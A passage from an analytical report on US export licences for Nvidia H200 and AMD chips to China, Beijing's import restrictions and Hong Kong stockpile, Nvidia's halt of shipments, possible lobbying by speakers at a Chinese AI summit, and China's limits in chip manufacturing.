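| Alibaba | 75,000 | – |
| DiDi | – | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | – | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | – |
| BYD | 4,000 | – |

These add up to 572,000 chips, about two thirds of the total. ByteDance and Tencent each received approval for 150,000, with the AMD chips going to subsidiaries, so the limit of 75,000 did not apply to a whole corporate group. BIS seems to have applied it to each legal entity, or perhaps to each supplier.

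If all 300,000 of the AMD chips in the table are MI325Xs, the 50% cap would require AMD to have shipped at least 600,000 of them to American customers. The published totals do not show whether it had. Some of the licences may have been for other AMD chips that the January conditions might not cover.

The licences allowed sales, but BIS's tables, dated 11 May, marked them "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia later made what it called limited shipments and then stopped.

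Both critics and defenders of BIS found support in the records. According to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, noted that officials had approved only about one chip in four and saw no sign that they were letting everything through. His figure is correct, but the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the review was, because suppliers may have asked for more than they expected to get and several distributors may have applied to serve the same customer.

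Chris McGuire, a former US official, was more alarmed by the buyers. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) noted that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are all on a Defense Department list of alleged Chinese military companies. Their combined 272,000 chips are about 31% of the total approved. McGuire said this raised doubts about whether the Commerce Department had conducted a serious security review. However, Inquisitr reported that some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences. The January rule also uses BIS's own definition of a military user and does not refer to the Defense Department's list. BIS could therefore have approved these companies without breaking its rule, in which case McGuire's complaint applies to the rule as much as to the officials.

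Mast's other findings are harder to explain away. He said that Nvidia's applications named two companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, that he suspected of being fronts for smuggling. The New York Times had reported that both had empty offices and links to companies under national security sanctions. Mast called them fake companies but did not say that BIS had approved sales through them. According to the committee, every application from Nvidia and AMD also rated the risk of diversion as "low", so the ratings are not much help in identifying the risky applications.

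Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pushed staff in recent months to speed up H200 approvals, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, a November 2026 article in The Information. The article cited three people with knowledge of the matter, two of whom said he had sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc relayed. A BIS spokesperson told CNBC that licensing decisions involve consultation among several agencies. This is consistent with the report, since Kessler could have consulted the other departments and then overruled them. If "recent months" means the summer and autumn, the pressure came after the period Mast's records cover, and the total number of approvals could be higher than 879,868.

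Nvidia described a slower process. Its spokesperson, John Rizzo, said that review and licensing had taken more than half a year and that the approvals came with strict conditions and limited volumes. Both accounts may be true, since Kessler may have wanted to speed up the process because the reviews were taking so long.

### Attempts in Congress to block sales

Congress sought a say in these licences soon after the January rule. Later that month, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, which would require BIS to notify congressional committees 30 days before licensing advanced chips for China, according to Pillsbury. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got the bill into the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Congress passes this defence bill every year,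 so a measure attached to it is much more likely to become law than a standalone bill. Lawmakers were moving to include three export control measures aimed at China, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

Nvidia had won a similar fight in 2025, when it persuaded Congress, with White House support, to drop the Gain AI Act. The act would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. The January rule's conditions on American supply have much the same aim, but BIS can change its rule far more easily than Congress can change a law.

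In November 2026 the politics turned against Nvidia. Huang stepped down as chief executive after news outlets reported that he had been romantically involved with a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner that the US government suspects of helping China obtain restricted chips. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). By then lawmakers were promoting at least three bills besides the AI OVERWATCH Act: the Chip Security Act (tracking chips after export), the MATCH Act (chipmaking equipment from allied countries) and the Remote Access Security Act (renting chips abroad).

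On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for putting chip measures into the defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), this was the last approval the sponsors needed to attach three of the bills: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. The AI OVERWATCH Act now also covered remote access.

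None of them would ban the H200 outright. According to Faisal, the AI OVERWATCH Act would prohibit sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The H200 would be in the second group. The effect on sales would depend on the procedure for blocking a licence. If it required a resolution that the president could veto, Congress would rarely succeed against an administration that wanted the sale, though the delay and publicity might still deter some buyers.

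Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and the January rule was still in force. Faisal wrote on 4 December that Washington still allowed H200s into China case by case, although Nvidia had stopped selling them there under its licences.

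## How Beijing limited H200 purchases, and what was delivered

Each H200 sale to China needed permission from both governments, and a US licence did not oblige Beijing to let the chips in. If Washington licensed 75,000 chips for a company and Beijing allowed it 10,000, the company could import 10,000. Trump said Xi had "responded positively" to the offer, but this did not commit any Chinese agency to approve a purchase.

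### Who decides in Beijing

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, has to approve each H200 purchase, according to *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, an August 2026 Tom's Hardware article based on Financial Times reporting. The NDRC and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which oversees the electronics industry, consulted companies about the chip. The internet regulator can also intervene on security grounds, as it did with the H20.

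Officials planned to convey their decision through "window guidance", according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*. This means telling companies privately what the government wants. A company then has no written rule to challenge and may not know how long the instruction will last. It usually has good reason to comply, because it depends on the same government for many other permits.

Window guidance lets officials treat Alibaba differently from a smaller company, and tighten or relax a limit without announcing the change. It also lets them avoid confirming that a policy exists. When a Reuters reporter asked whether China had told companies not to use the H20, Lin Jian, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, replied, "I am not aware of the situation you mentioned."

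There is no official record of Chinese approvals and deliveries to check, and almost every figure comes from unnamed people who spoke to journalists. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that neither the NDRC nor the industry ministry responded when Reuters asked about H200 imports in November 2026. The American figures are more reliable because many come from published licensing records.

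### The case for buying

Cloud companies wanted the H200 mainly for training. A representative of one Chinese provider told Caixin, as relayed by Geopolitechs, that domestic chips only matched the H20, and that cloud companies had been willing to pay a premium even for the H20. Another thought domestic chips were already good enough for some inference but said China was short of compute for training large models. An analyst at a chip design firm said the H200 also appealed because much existing code was written for Nvidia's Hopper generation, so companies could use the chips almost immediately after installing them.

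Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, also saw a benefit, even though his association represents the industry that stood to lose customers to Nvidia. He said in an interview that importing advanced chips could relieve the pressure of demand from AI research and other fields, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, a commentary from MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China.

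The companies' interests were also mixed. Alibaba hoped to buy H200s but also designs its own AI chips, and in early 2026 it went ahead with the Zhenwu 810E, a high-end chip for both training and inference. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, a survey of the Chinese debate by Wang and Delach, two student analysts at Georgetown University, takes this as a sign of how much priority China gives to domestic chips. But a company that wanted H200s and doubted it could get enough of them would do the same.

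### The case against

Hu Xijin, a media commentator with a large following, called the American decision a "strategy in plain sight". He thought Washington wanted Chinese companies to keep using American chips until they depended on them, which would bring the United States profits and make China less determined to develop its own. Hu did not rule out limited purchases, but he said every order had to speed up China's technological progress.

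Some American supporters of the sales expected the same effect as Hu but considered it desirable. According to Wang and Delach, Jensen Huang and David Sacks, a former adviser to Trump on AI, argued that exports would make Chinese companies dependent on American software over the long term. Officials in Beijing could read this argument too, which may have made the offer harder for them to accept.

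The dependence would come largely from CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. Code tuned for CUDA needs reworking before it runs well on Huawei's chips, which use a rival system called CANN. The more code a company writes for Nvidia's chips, the more work it takes to switch. One of the cloud representatives who spoke to Caixin dismissed this worry, pointing out that China had once imported all its computers and later made its own. The comparison is somewhat weak, because Chinese-made computers could run the same software as imported ones, while Huawei's chips can't run CUDA code directly.

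Xiang Ligang, a prominent technology commentator, was more hostile than Hu. He argued that the United States could approve sales one day and ban them the next, and the history of the H20 is a good example. After a sudden ban, a company could still use the chips it already owns but couldn't add to them or replace them. That is a serious problem for a company that has planned several years of growth around one supplier, but a smaller one for a company that buys a single batch to train its next model.

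Xiang also feared that Nvidia's chips might contain hidden means of monitoring or control, as Chinese regulators had alleged of the H20. He cited public remarks by American lawmakers and officials but offered no technical evidence about the H200.

His claim that China did not need the chips is less convincing. He said there had been no shortage after China stopped buying the H20, that some computing centres were underused, and that China could pool its capacity across regions. The cloud companies described a shortage. Both could be right if the idle centres have the wrong chips or too few of them in one place. Pooling works reasonably well for inference, because a distant centre can answer a user's question on its own. Training is harder to spread across regions because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

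The most directly commercial objection was that the H200 could hurt Chinese chipmakers. Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) noted that it could take sales from Cambricon and Moore Threads, two domestic designers that were just gaining ground. Losing sales would also give them less experience with large customers, whose engineers find software faults that a chip's designer has missed. State newspapers made related arguments. *Economic Daily* said that domestic AI chips were already on official procurement lists, and *People's Daily* stressed the need for Chinese breakthroughs in chip architecture, manufacturing and programming tools.

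A semiconductor consultant quoted by Geopolitechs doubted that the damage would be large in the short term. He estimated that Chinese cloud companies needed at least four million GPUs, and said none yet treated domestic chips as its main choice. If he was right, importing 400,000 H200s would meet at most a tenth of the need and leave far more demand than Chinese suppliers could satisfy. But he expected imports to increase reliance on Nvidia's software in the long run. His estimates support limiting imports more than banning them.

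### Tying imports to Chinese chips

Chinese officials considered a compromise in December 2025. They regarded buying advanced American chips as a temporary way to ease the shortage of chips for training, and one option was to tie each company's H200 quota to the number of domestic chips it bought and used. This would give cloud companies the hardware they wanted while guaranteeing Chinese chipmakers a customer.

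The effect of such a quota would depend on how officials counted. If they required one domestic chip for every H200, a company could import 100,000 H200s by buying 100,000 domestic chips. If each domestic chip had the same total processing performance as an H20, those chips would provide only about 13% of the combined computing performance. If officials instead required equal computing performance, the company would need nearly 670,000 of them. The consultant put Huawei's shipments at between 500,000 and one million, mostly to government-backed buyers, and said no other Chinese designer had shipped more than 100,000. Companies could not have found enough Chinese chips to meet a strict quota, so it could have worked almost like a ban.

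The government was still exploring the idea in early 2026, according to Wang and Delach. By July, officials had turned to a different division, in which companies would use H200s for training and give priority to Chinese chips for inference. This suited the strengths of the Chinese chips and would leave their designers the part of the market that grows with the number of users. But it is hard to enforce, because an H200 can do either job. To check, officials would need to know what each company was running, and a company with spare H200s between training runs would be tempted to use them for customers.

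### From the first consultations to the first deliveries

On 9 December 2025, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun responded to Trump's announcement by saying that China had always supported mutually beneficial cooperation with the United States. He did not say whether China would allow purchases. Geopolitechs interpreted his statement as a notably positive signal, in contrast to the Commerce Ministry's complaints when Washington reopened sales of the H20. This interpretation seems to read too much into a stock phrase, because the Commerce Ministry's statement on the H20 also praised mutually beneficial cooperation.

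Within days, the NDRC and the industry ministry summoned Alibaba and other large technology companies to ask how many H200s they needed. The companies expected an answer soon, but in January officials reportedly asked companies to pause their orders while the government decided. When AGI-Next took place, Chinese developers still did not know whether they could buy the chip.

Later that month, Beijing approved orders for about 400,000 H200s from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, according to MERICS. Smaller companies had to wait, and MERICS thought the uncertainty was pushing them towards Chinese suppliers. Wendy Chang, a senior analyst there, called the decision a "reality check" for China's chip ambitions, because the leading AI companies still needed Nvidia to keep up.

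The approval had little immediate effect. Its conditions were restrictive, and the three companies had not placed orders when Wang and Delach wrote about it. They may have disliked the conditions or been waiting for Washington. By early February the State Department was pressing for tighter terms and a national security review before any customer received a licence. Both governments were therefore holding up sales in the first months of 2026.

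The three companies also could not have used the full approval. Their American licences to May covered only 225,000 Nvidia chips in total, so they would have fallen well short of 400,000 even if Beijing had imposed no further conditions.

By May, American licences had removed much of the US barrier to sales, but Nvidia seems to have delivered no chips by the time Trump met Xi that month. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Nvidia's Chinese sales had already collapsed in the autumn of 2025, before anyone in China could legally buy an H200, though Tom's Hardware attributed the lost share to Beijing's block on the chip.

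In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training. The total could be fewer than 200,000, according to AsiaOne's account, which was less than half the January figure and would cover more companies. Either Beijing had changed its mind or the January approvals had been more conditional than they sounded. In mid-July, a US trade official told a congressional hearing that exporters had shipped only a very small quantity under their licences.

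Deliveries on a noticeable scale began in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times, which cited two people with knowledge of the matter. Tom's Hardware described this as the first meaningful movement of the chips into mainland China since Trump's announcement more than eight months earlier. By November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to one of Reuters' sources. For a company with a US licence for 75,000, that was about 13% of the permitted number.

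### The chips in Hong Kong

Regulators wanted companies to keep most of their licensed H200s off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong. The Financial Times reported that each company was licensed to buy up to 100,000 chips, more than the 75,000 in the American records. BIS may have raised the limit after May, or the newspaper's sources may have counted chips from more than one supplier.

Beijing did not explain why Hong Kong was more acceptable. One possible reason is that companies could use the chips there while Beijing reserved mainland data centres for Chinese products. But according to Tom's Hardware, Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run so many chips, which would make the permission of little use. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them could need 420 megawatts, before counting the rest of each server and the cooling.

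Nvidia was holding about 500,000 H200s in August, mostly built for Chinese customers. In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. American licensing records show that BIS had approved 879,868 chips by May. At least 300,000 of those were AMD's, so at most about 580,000 were Nvidia's. If the Hong Kong figure is accurate and all the chips travelled under licences, BIS must have approved more after May. Alternatively, the figure given to Reuters may be slightly too high.

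The numbers for the different stages are easy to confuse, partly because some include AMD's chips and others do not:

| Stage | Number of chips | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requested by exporters in US licence applications | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | Records to May 2026 |
| Licensed by the United States | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | December 2025 to May 2026 |
| Approved by Beijing for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent | About 400,000 H200s | January 2026 |
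| Beijing's later plan for all companies | Possibly fewer than 200,000 H200s | July 2026 |
| Stored in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Early November 2026 |
| Delivered to the mainland | About 10,000 H200s for each of several companies | By early November 2026 |

Some chips also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three people who spoke to Reuters but did not give a quantity. The true number of H200s in China is therefore somewhat higher than the reported deliveries, and could be much higher if earlier smuggling is included.

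Prices suggest that the low deliveries were not due to weak demand. By the end of October, a mainland seller was offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with banned Blackwell chips were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. Scarce memory probably contributed to the increase, and an asking price does not prove a sale.

Orders for a weaker product also suggest that Chinese companies had limited access to H200s. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to AsiaOne. That is nearly $12,000 a card. The companies would probably have ordered fewer if they could buy H200s freely. However, the report covers orders rather than deliveries, and Chinese authorities had blocked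 another of Nvidia's compliant cards, the RTX Pro 6000D, only a year before.

### Nvidia stops shipping

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia told investors that it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter ending 25 October. It had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, made the announcement. She had become interim chief executive after Huang resigned the week before.

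The $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China was about half of what Nvidia had earned from the H20 in its last quarter before the April 2025 restriction, and nearly 50 times its H20 sales in the autumn of 2025. It made up only about 2% of Nvidia's total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter. Xiang had argued in December 2025 that Nvidia needed to sell its H200 stock to China to avoid financial trouble. These results are strong evidence against that claim, although his prediction that Beijing would allow only a tiny quantity of imports was nearly right.

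Kress did not say how many chips the $2.4 billion represented, and Nvidia does not publish a Chinese price for the H200. One public price comes from a university that bought two H200 cards in October for 437,350 yuan each, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026). That is roughly $65,000:

$2.4 billion ÷ $65,000 per chip ≈ 37,000 chips

This is likely to be a minimum, because the university's price probably includes a reseller's profit and Nvidia sells to large customers for less. If we assume Nvidia received $30,000 a chip, the same revenue would represent 80,000 chips. But the count could also be too high, because "Hopper data centre products" could include complete boards or other Hopper models as well as individual H200s.

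Four companies with 10,000 chips each would account for the minimum but not for 80,000. The remaining chips could have gone to other buyers, or to customers who kept them in Hong Kong, if Nvidia counts those sales as Chinese. Journalists' sources may also have missed some deliveries. In any of these cases, Nvidia cannot have booked most of the Hong Kong stockpile as sales to China that quarter, because 600,000 chips at $30,000 each would be worth $18 billion.

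Kress gave no reason for stopping and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). On the same day, Nvidia announced a board committee to oversee national security policy, export controls and trade risk, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

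Beijing's restrictions are the simplest explanation. With hundreds of thousands of chips already waiting in Hong Kong, Nvidia had little reason to send more. But that does not fully explain a complete stop, since Nvidia could have kept supplying the few thousand chips at a time that the NDRC was letting through, unless those approvals had also stopped.

American politics may account for the rest. Huang had said in April that giving up the market would be "a disservice to our country", but he was gone, and Congress was considering new limits. The US government had also issued new export rules on 16 November, the day before Kress spoke. New management could reasonably have decided that 2% of revenue was not worth the trouble. Nobody at Nvidia has said so publicly, and the main evidence for this explanation is the timing.

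Nvidia forecast revenue of about $130 billion for the following quarter, assuming no sales of data-centre computing products in China, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Nvidia could still resume shipments without a change in American policy if Beijing agreed. The halt did not apply to AMD, which had its own American licences.

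## Were the speakers lobbying Beijing?

Alibaba and Tencent both stood to gain if Beijing let in the H200, so there is reason to be cautious about their researchers' public complaints of a lack of compute. On 11 January 2026, the day after the summit, Semafor reported that "one China tech analyst" had suggested the speakers were trying to lobby Beijing to allow purchases of the chip. Semafor gave this half a sentence and offered no evidence, and the analyst's identity and original wording remain unknown.

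The suggestion is hard to judge without knowing who made it. It would deserve a lot of weight if it came from an insider who knew that the companies had agreed on a message, but much less if it came from an outsider guessing at motives from the news coverage. The comment came so quickly that an outsider seems more likely.

### The case for the suggestion

The timing is consistent with lobbying. Nusca (2026) wrote in *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders* on 8 January that Chinese officials had reportedly asked some technology companies to halt their orders. The summit took place two days later, when any company that wanted the chip had a new reason to worry. Semafor said that Beijing was "reportedly poised" to approve imports, but companies would still have had reason to argue over quantities and conditions.

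After the summit, Raffaele Huang and Tracy Qu of the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had recently told some companies to buy H200s only for "necessary" uses, such as advanced AI research (reposted in JL, 2026, *Chinese AI Leaders Now Admit They Can't Surpass US Without Better Chips*). Lin's contrast between serving customers and doing research is close to what a company would say to justify a purchase under this guidance. But he may not have known about it when he spoke. The Journal didn't give a more exact date for the guidance than "recently", and GovCon Wire's *US Rules Create Chip Bottleneck for China's AI Push* (2026) dates the article to the Thursday after the summit.

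Officials could easily have followed the discussion, which took place at a leading state university and soon appeared online. Any complaint about scarce compute also supports the case for importing the H200 to some extent, even if the speaker doesn't mention the chip. An open request might have been awkward while the government was promoting Chinese chips.

Three of the four panellists also came from companies with financial ties. Alibaba and Tencent both back Zhipu, according to TechCentral. These ties give the companies some common interests, but they are not evidence that the panellists coordinated their remarks.

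### The case against it

Yao's remarks are the hardest to explain as lobbying. Tencent wanted H200s, yet he gave the most optimistic answer on the panel and thought attitudes mattered more than chips. When he did call for better hardware, he wanted a breakthrough in lithography, which would help China make its own chips. That is closer to Beijing's policy of self-reliance than to the case for buying from Nvidia.

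Lin fits the lobbying explanation better, since he complained about compute directly. But he was replying to a question about China's chances, and the Journal described his 20% as an "on-the-spot guess". He also argued that scarcity can encourage innovation. That would be an odd argument for someone lobbying for imports, because Hu Xijin and other critics of the H200 could have used it to keep the chip out.

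Alibaba also had a more direct way to make its case, since officials had asked it in December how many H200s it needed. A public hint from a researcher would have added little, except perhaps some sympathy from the rest of the industry.

The debate that Wang and Delach surveyed shows that the subject wasn't taboo either. A speaker could therefore have argued for the H200, though an employee of a company awaiting approval might have been more careful than an outside commentator. No speaker argued for it in the published versions of the discussion.

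People at Chinese technology companies told the Journal that the H200, two generations behind Rubin, was no longer good enough for training the most advanced models. If the speakers agreed, they had less reason to lobby for it. But a chip can be inadequate for the best models and still be much better than the alternatives, and the cloud companies that spoke to Caixin wanted the H200 for training. People who hoped for Blackwell chips also had a reason to understate the H200's value. Companies did buy H200s later, when they could.

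### Could Zhipu have bought the chip?

Tang's position was different, because Zhipu probably could not have bought H200s even with Beijing's permission. In a rule published in the Federal Register (2025), BIS added Zhipu and nine related companies to the Entity List on 16 January 2025, saying their AI research had advanced China's military modernisation. Since then, suppliers have needed a licence to sell these companies anything subject to US export rules, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. Zhipu was still on the US government's screening list on 29 April 2026, according to Open Gov's *Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology Co., Ltd* (2026).

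Zhipu's Entity List restrictions still applied under the H200 policy. BIS describes Entity List requirements as "supplemental" to its other rules, so a sale has to satisfy both. A sale to Zhipu would also have failed the January rule's condition that no party be on the list. BIS could still legally have granted a licence, but Zhipu could hardly have counted on getting one.

Zhipu might have gained indirectly. It relies heavily on other companies' computing infrastructure, and if Alibaba or Tencent had moved their own training to H200s, they might have had more of their older chips to rent out. Renting the H200s themselves would have been harder, because the January rule requires buyers to keep prohibited users from accessing them remotely. But imports would also have helped competitors such as Alibaba's Qwen team, which would have had chips that Zhipu could not buy, so it is not obvious that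 Tang would have wanted Beijing to approve them.

Zhipu publicly stressed how well it could manage without American technology. When BIS listed it, the company said it had all the core technology it needed and that the listing would not significantly affect its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. Four days after the summit, it said it had created an image-generation model using only Huawei chips, the Journal reported. These statements make Zhipu an unlikely advocate for Nvidia, though they are no more disinterested than Lin's, because a blacklisted company has to reassure its customers.

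### Other audiences for the pessimism

Zhipu and MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, had just listed their shares in Hong Kong, together raising more than $1 billion that month. Tom's Hardware's *China's $1 billion AI IPO week highlights the limits of capital without compute* said that the listings had triggered the warnings from inside the industry. The listings and the warnings came close together, but nothing in the speakers' remarks suggests that one caused the other.

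The listing makes Tang's pessimism more believable. The founder of a newly listed company would normally want to tell investors that it is catching up, but Tang told them the gap might be widening. He may have wanted to lower expectations, or to present efficiency as one of Zhipu's strengths. The remark did no lasting harm to the share price, which had risen more than tenfold by June, according to Quartz (2026).

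Lin may have been speaking partly to his own employer. He complained about how Alibaba divided its compute as well as how much it had. Alibaba could have given his team more chips by serving fewer customers, or by buying more of whatever was available, without any decision from Beijing. There was also a case for a bigger budget, since UBS analysts estimated that China's leading internet companies had combined capital spending of about $57 billion in 2025, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. Longport, a financial news platform, similarly concluded from the summit that Chinese companies needed to step back from delivery work and put resources into research that might fail.

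The moderator, Li Guangmi, made the plainest request for compute. Stellar Moments' *Can China's AI Lead the World in the Next Five Years* (2026) identifies him as the chief executive of Shixiang Technology. In ChinaTalk's translation, Li closed the panel by calling for more capital and compute for China's AI industry, so that young researchers could use GPUs for three to five years. He hoped this would produce several Chinese equivalents of Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. In the Geopolitechs version, he asks for compute and patience but does not mention capital. Li came closest of anyone on the stage to lobbying for chips, but he did not say who should supply them. Investors could have met his request by paying for Huawei chips or for rented computing capacity abroad.

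Tang made the only direct appeal to the government. He asked it to free people like Lin from delivery work, and he also mentioned competition between large and small companies and the difficulties of start-ups. This is fairly strong evidence against the lobbying theory, because Tang was willing to tell the government publicly what he wanted and did not ask for imported chips.

Potential recruits were another likely audience. According to Geopolitechs, Yao was making his first public appearance in his new role at Tencent. A researcher who has just left OpenAI for a Chinese company has good reason to sound hopeful about Chinese AI, so his optimism deserves the same suspicion as Lin's pessimism. Lin's answer would not have helped Alibaba recruit anyone, since few researchers want to join a team with too little compute for research.

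Washington seems the least likely target, because Chinese complaints about chips tend to strengthen the American case for export controls. CFR (the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank) argues that the controls are the only US policy that can slow China's progress in AI. It cites public statements by DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and China's premier, Li Qiang, that the controls are China's biggest constraint. Someone who wanted Washington to loosen the controls would have done better to say that they weren't working.

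### What the later approvals can show

Later in January, Beijing approved about 400,000 H200s for Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. The approval is weak evidence that the speakers had lobbied successfully, because the list of buyers doesn't closely match the list of speakers. Nobody from ByteDance spoke, and Domino Theory's *Nvidia's H200 Is Headed to Chinese Military Firms* reported that DeepSeek, which had not attended, would also get some chips. The mismatch doesn't rule out influence, since successful lobbying could have helped the whole industry, but large companies that needed many chips were the obvious buyers anyway.

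Domino Theory attributes the two governments' decisions to a lobbying campaign that Jensen Huang had run on both sides of the Pacific for much of the previous year. Given that campaign, a decision a few weeks after the summit is almost no evidence of the summit's effect. If Semafor was right that Beijing was already close to approving imports, officials may have made up their minds before Lin spoke.

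The approval also had little effect at first. Nvidia had made about 250,000 new H200s by early March, when it reportedly stopped production to wait for Beijing, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank (IFP, 2026). In mid-March, Huang said that Nvidia had obtained Chinese approvals and would restart production. Yet Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026) reports that Chinese companies still had not bought a single H200 by mid-May. If the speakers hoped to change Beijing's policy, they had achieved very little after four months.

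On 30 April, the research firm Trivium China (2026) was still calling the refusal to admit H200s a "huge mistake". It said the industry had been warning for months that it did not have enough chips even to serve its customers. Beijing relented somewhat in the summer. Qianer Liu reported in *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia H200 Chips* that the new approvals would offset a shortage caused by soaring demand. This suggests a simpler explanation than lobbying at the summit: the shortage led companies to complain and, when it got worse, led officials to allow some imports. Complaints may have helped officials notice the problem, but showing that the remarks at AGI-Next made a difference would require more specific evidence, such as an official citing them or a company admitting that it had planned them.

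A statement can serve the speaker's interests and still be true. What self-interest changes is how much a listener should learn from it. Suppose that a company short of chips would complain nine times out of ten, and that a company with enough would still complain six times out of ten because it wanted more. A listener who thought a shortage was as likely as not should then raise the probability to 60% on hearing a complaint:

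0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

If companies with enough chips complained only one time in ten, the same complaint would raise the probability of a shortage to 90%. These numbers are invented, but Lin's remark is probably closer to the first case, which makes it weak evidence of a shortage. The suspicion that he was lobbying does not make a shortage less likely.

Some people who were not trying to buy H200s came to similar conclusions. In written testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, named access to large-scale compute and capital as particular constraints on China's AI industry. Premier Li's statement is less independent, because he may have blamed US export controls in the hope of having them lifted. But Lin was telling Beijing something its own premier had already said.

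## Why China's output of advanced chips is limited

Chinese companies would need Nvidia much less if Chinese factories could supply enough good AI chips. Yao said at the summit that this might take a breakthrough in lithography, but Chinese manufacturers have trouble at other stages of production too. A designer first lays out an AI chip's billions of transistors (tiny electronic switches) with specialised software. A foundry then prints many copies of the layout on a silicon disc called a wafer. A packaging factory cuts the wafer into rectangular pieces called dies and joins the working ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Buyers usually call the finished package a chip. An assembler then wires many packages together in servers, and programmers have to get models to run well on them.

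China has companies that can do each of these jobs, but not yet at the standard or on the scale of Nvidia's suppliers. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much slower, so in total they will provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

### Design software

Designers lay out chips with electronic design automation (EDA) software, and American companies such as Synopsys and Cadence make the leading products. The US government restricted EDA tools for advanced chips in 2022. In 2025 it imposed much broader limits, then lifted them within two months as part of a trade deal involving rare earths. Huawei stayed cut off because it is on a US blacklist.

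Huawei, the foundry SMIC and Chinese universities developed their own design tools, and Huawei has released several phone processors designed without American ones. In *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart one of these processors, the Kirin 9030, and found only one set of standard cells, the ready-made blocks from which designers build circuits. TSMC's customers can choose between a compact set and a faster one. Ahmad and Wagner thought the narrower choice probably reflected SMIC's smaller customer base and China's weaker design software.

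Still, manufacturing capacity probably limits output more than chip design does. In July 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) called SMIC's limited capacity the more immediate constraint. "7 nm" is the name of a manufacturing generation. Smaller numbers mean newer processes with more tightly packed transistors, but they no longer correspond to the size of any particular part.

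### How light limits the size of a circuit

A lithography machine shines light onto a mask, a plate that carries the circuit pattern, and focuses a reduced image onto a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. Light spreads out as it passes through fine details, so a pattern that is too fine blurs. Engineers estimate the limit with this formula:

smallest feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

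The numerical aperture measures the range of angles over which the machine's optics can collect light. The factor k1 depends on the rest of the process, such as the mask and the coating. Engineers can lower it with better techniques, but not below 0.25 when they print evenly spaced lines in one exposure. A value of 0.28 is close to the practical limit.

The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. They are called immersion machines because a film of water between the lens and the wafer raises the numerical aperture to 1.35. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard models have a numerical aperture of 0.33. With the same k1 for both:

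Immersion DUV: 0.28 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 40 nanometres

EUV: 0.28 × 13.5 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 11 nanometres

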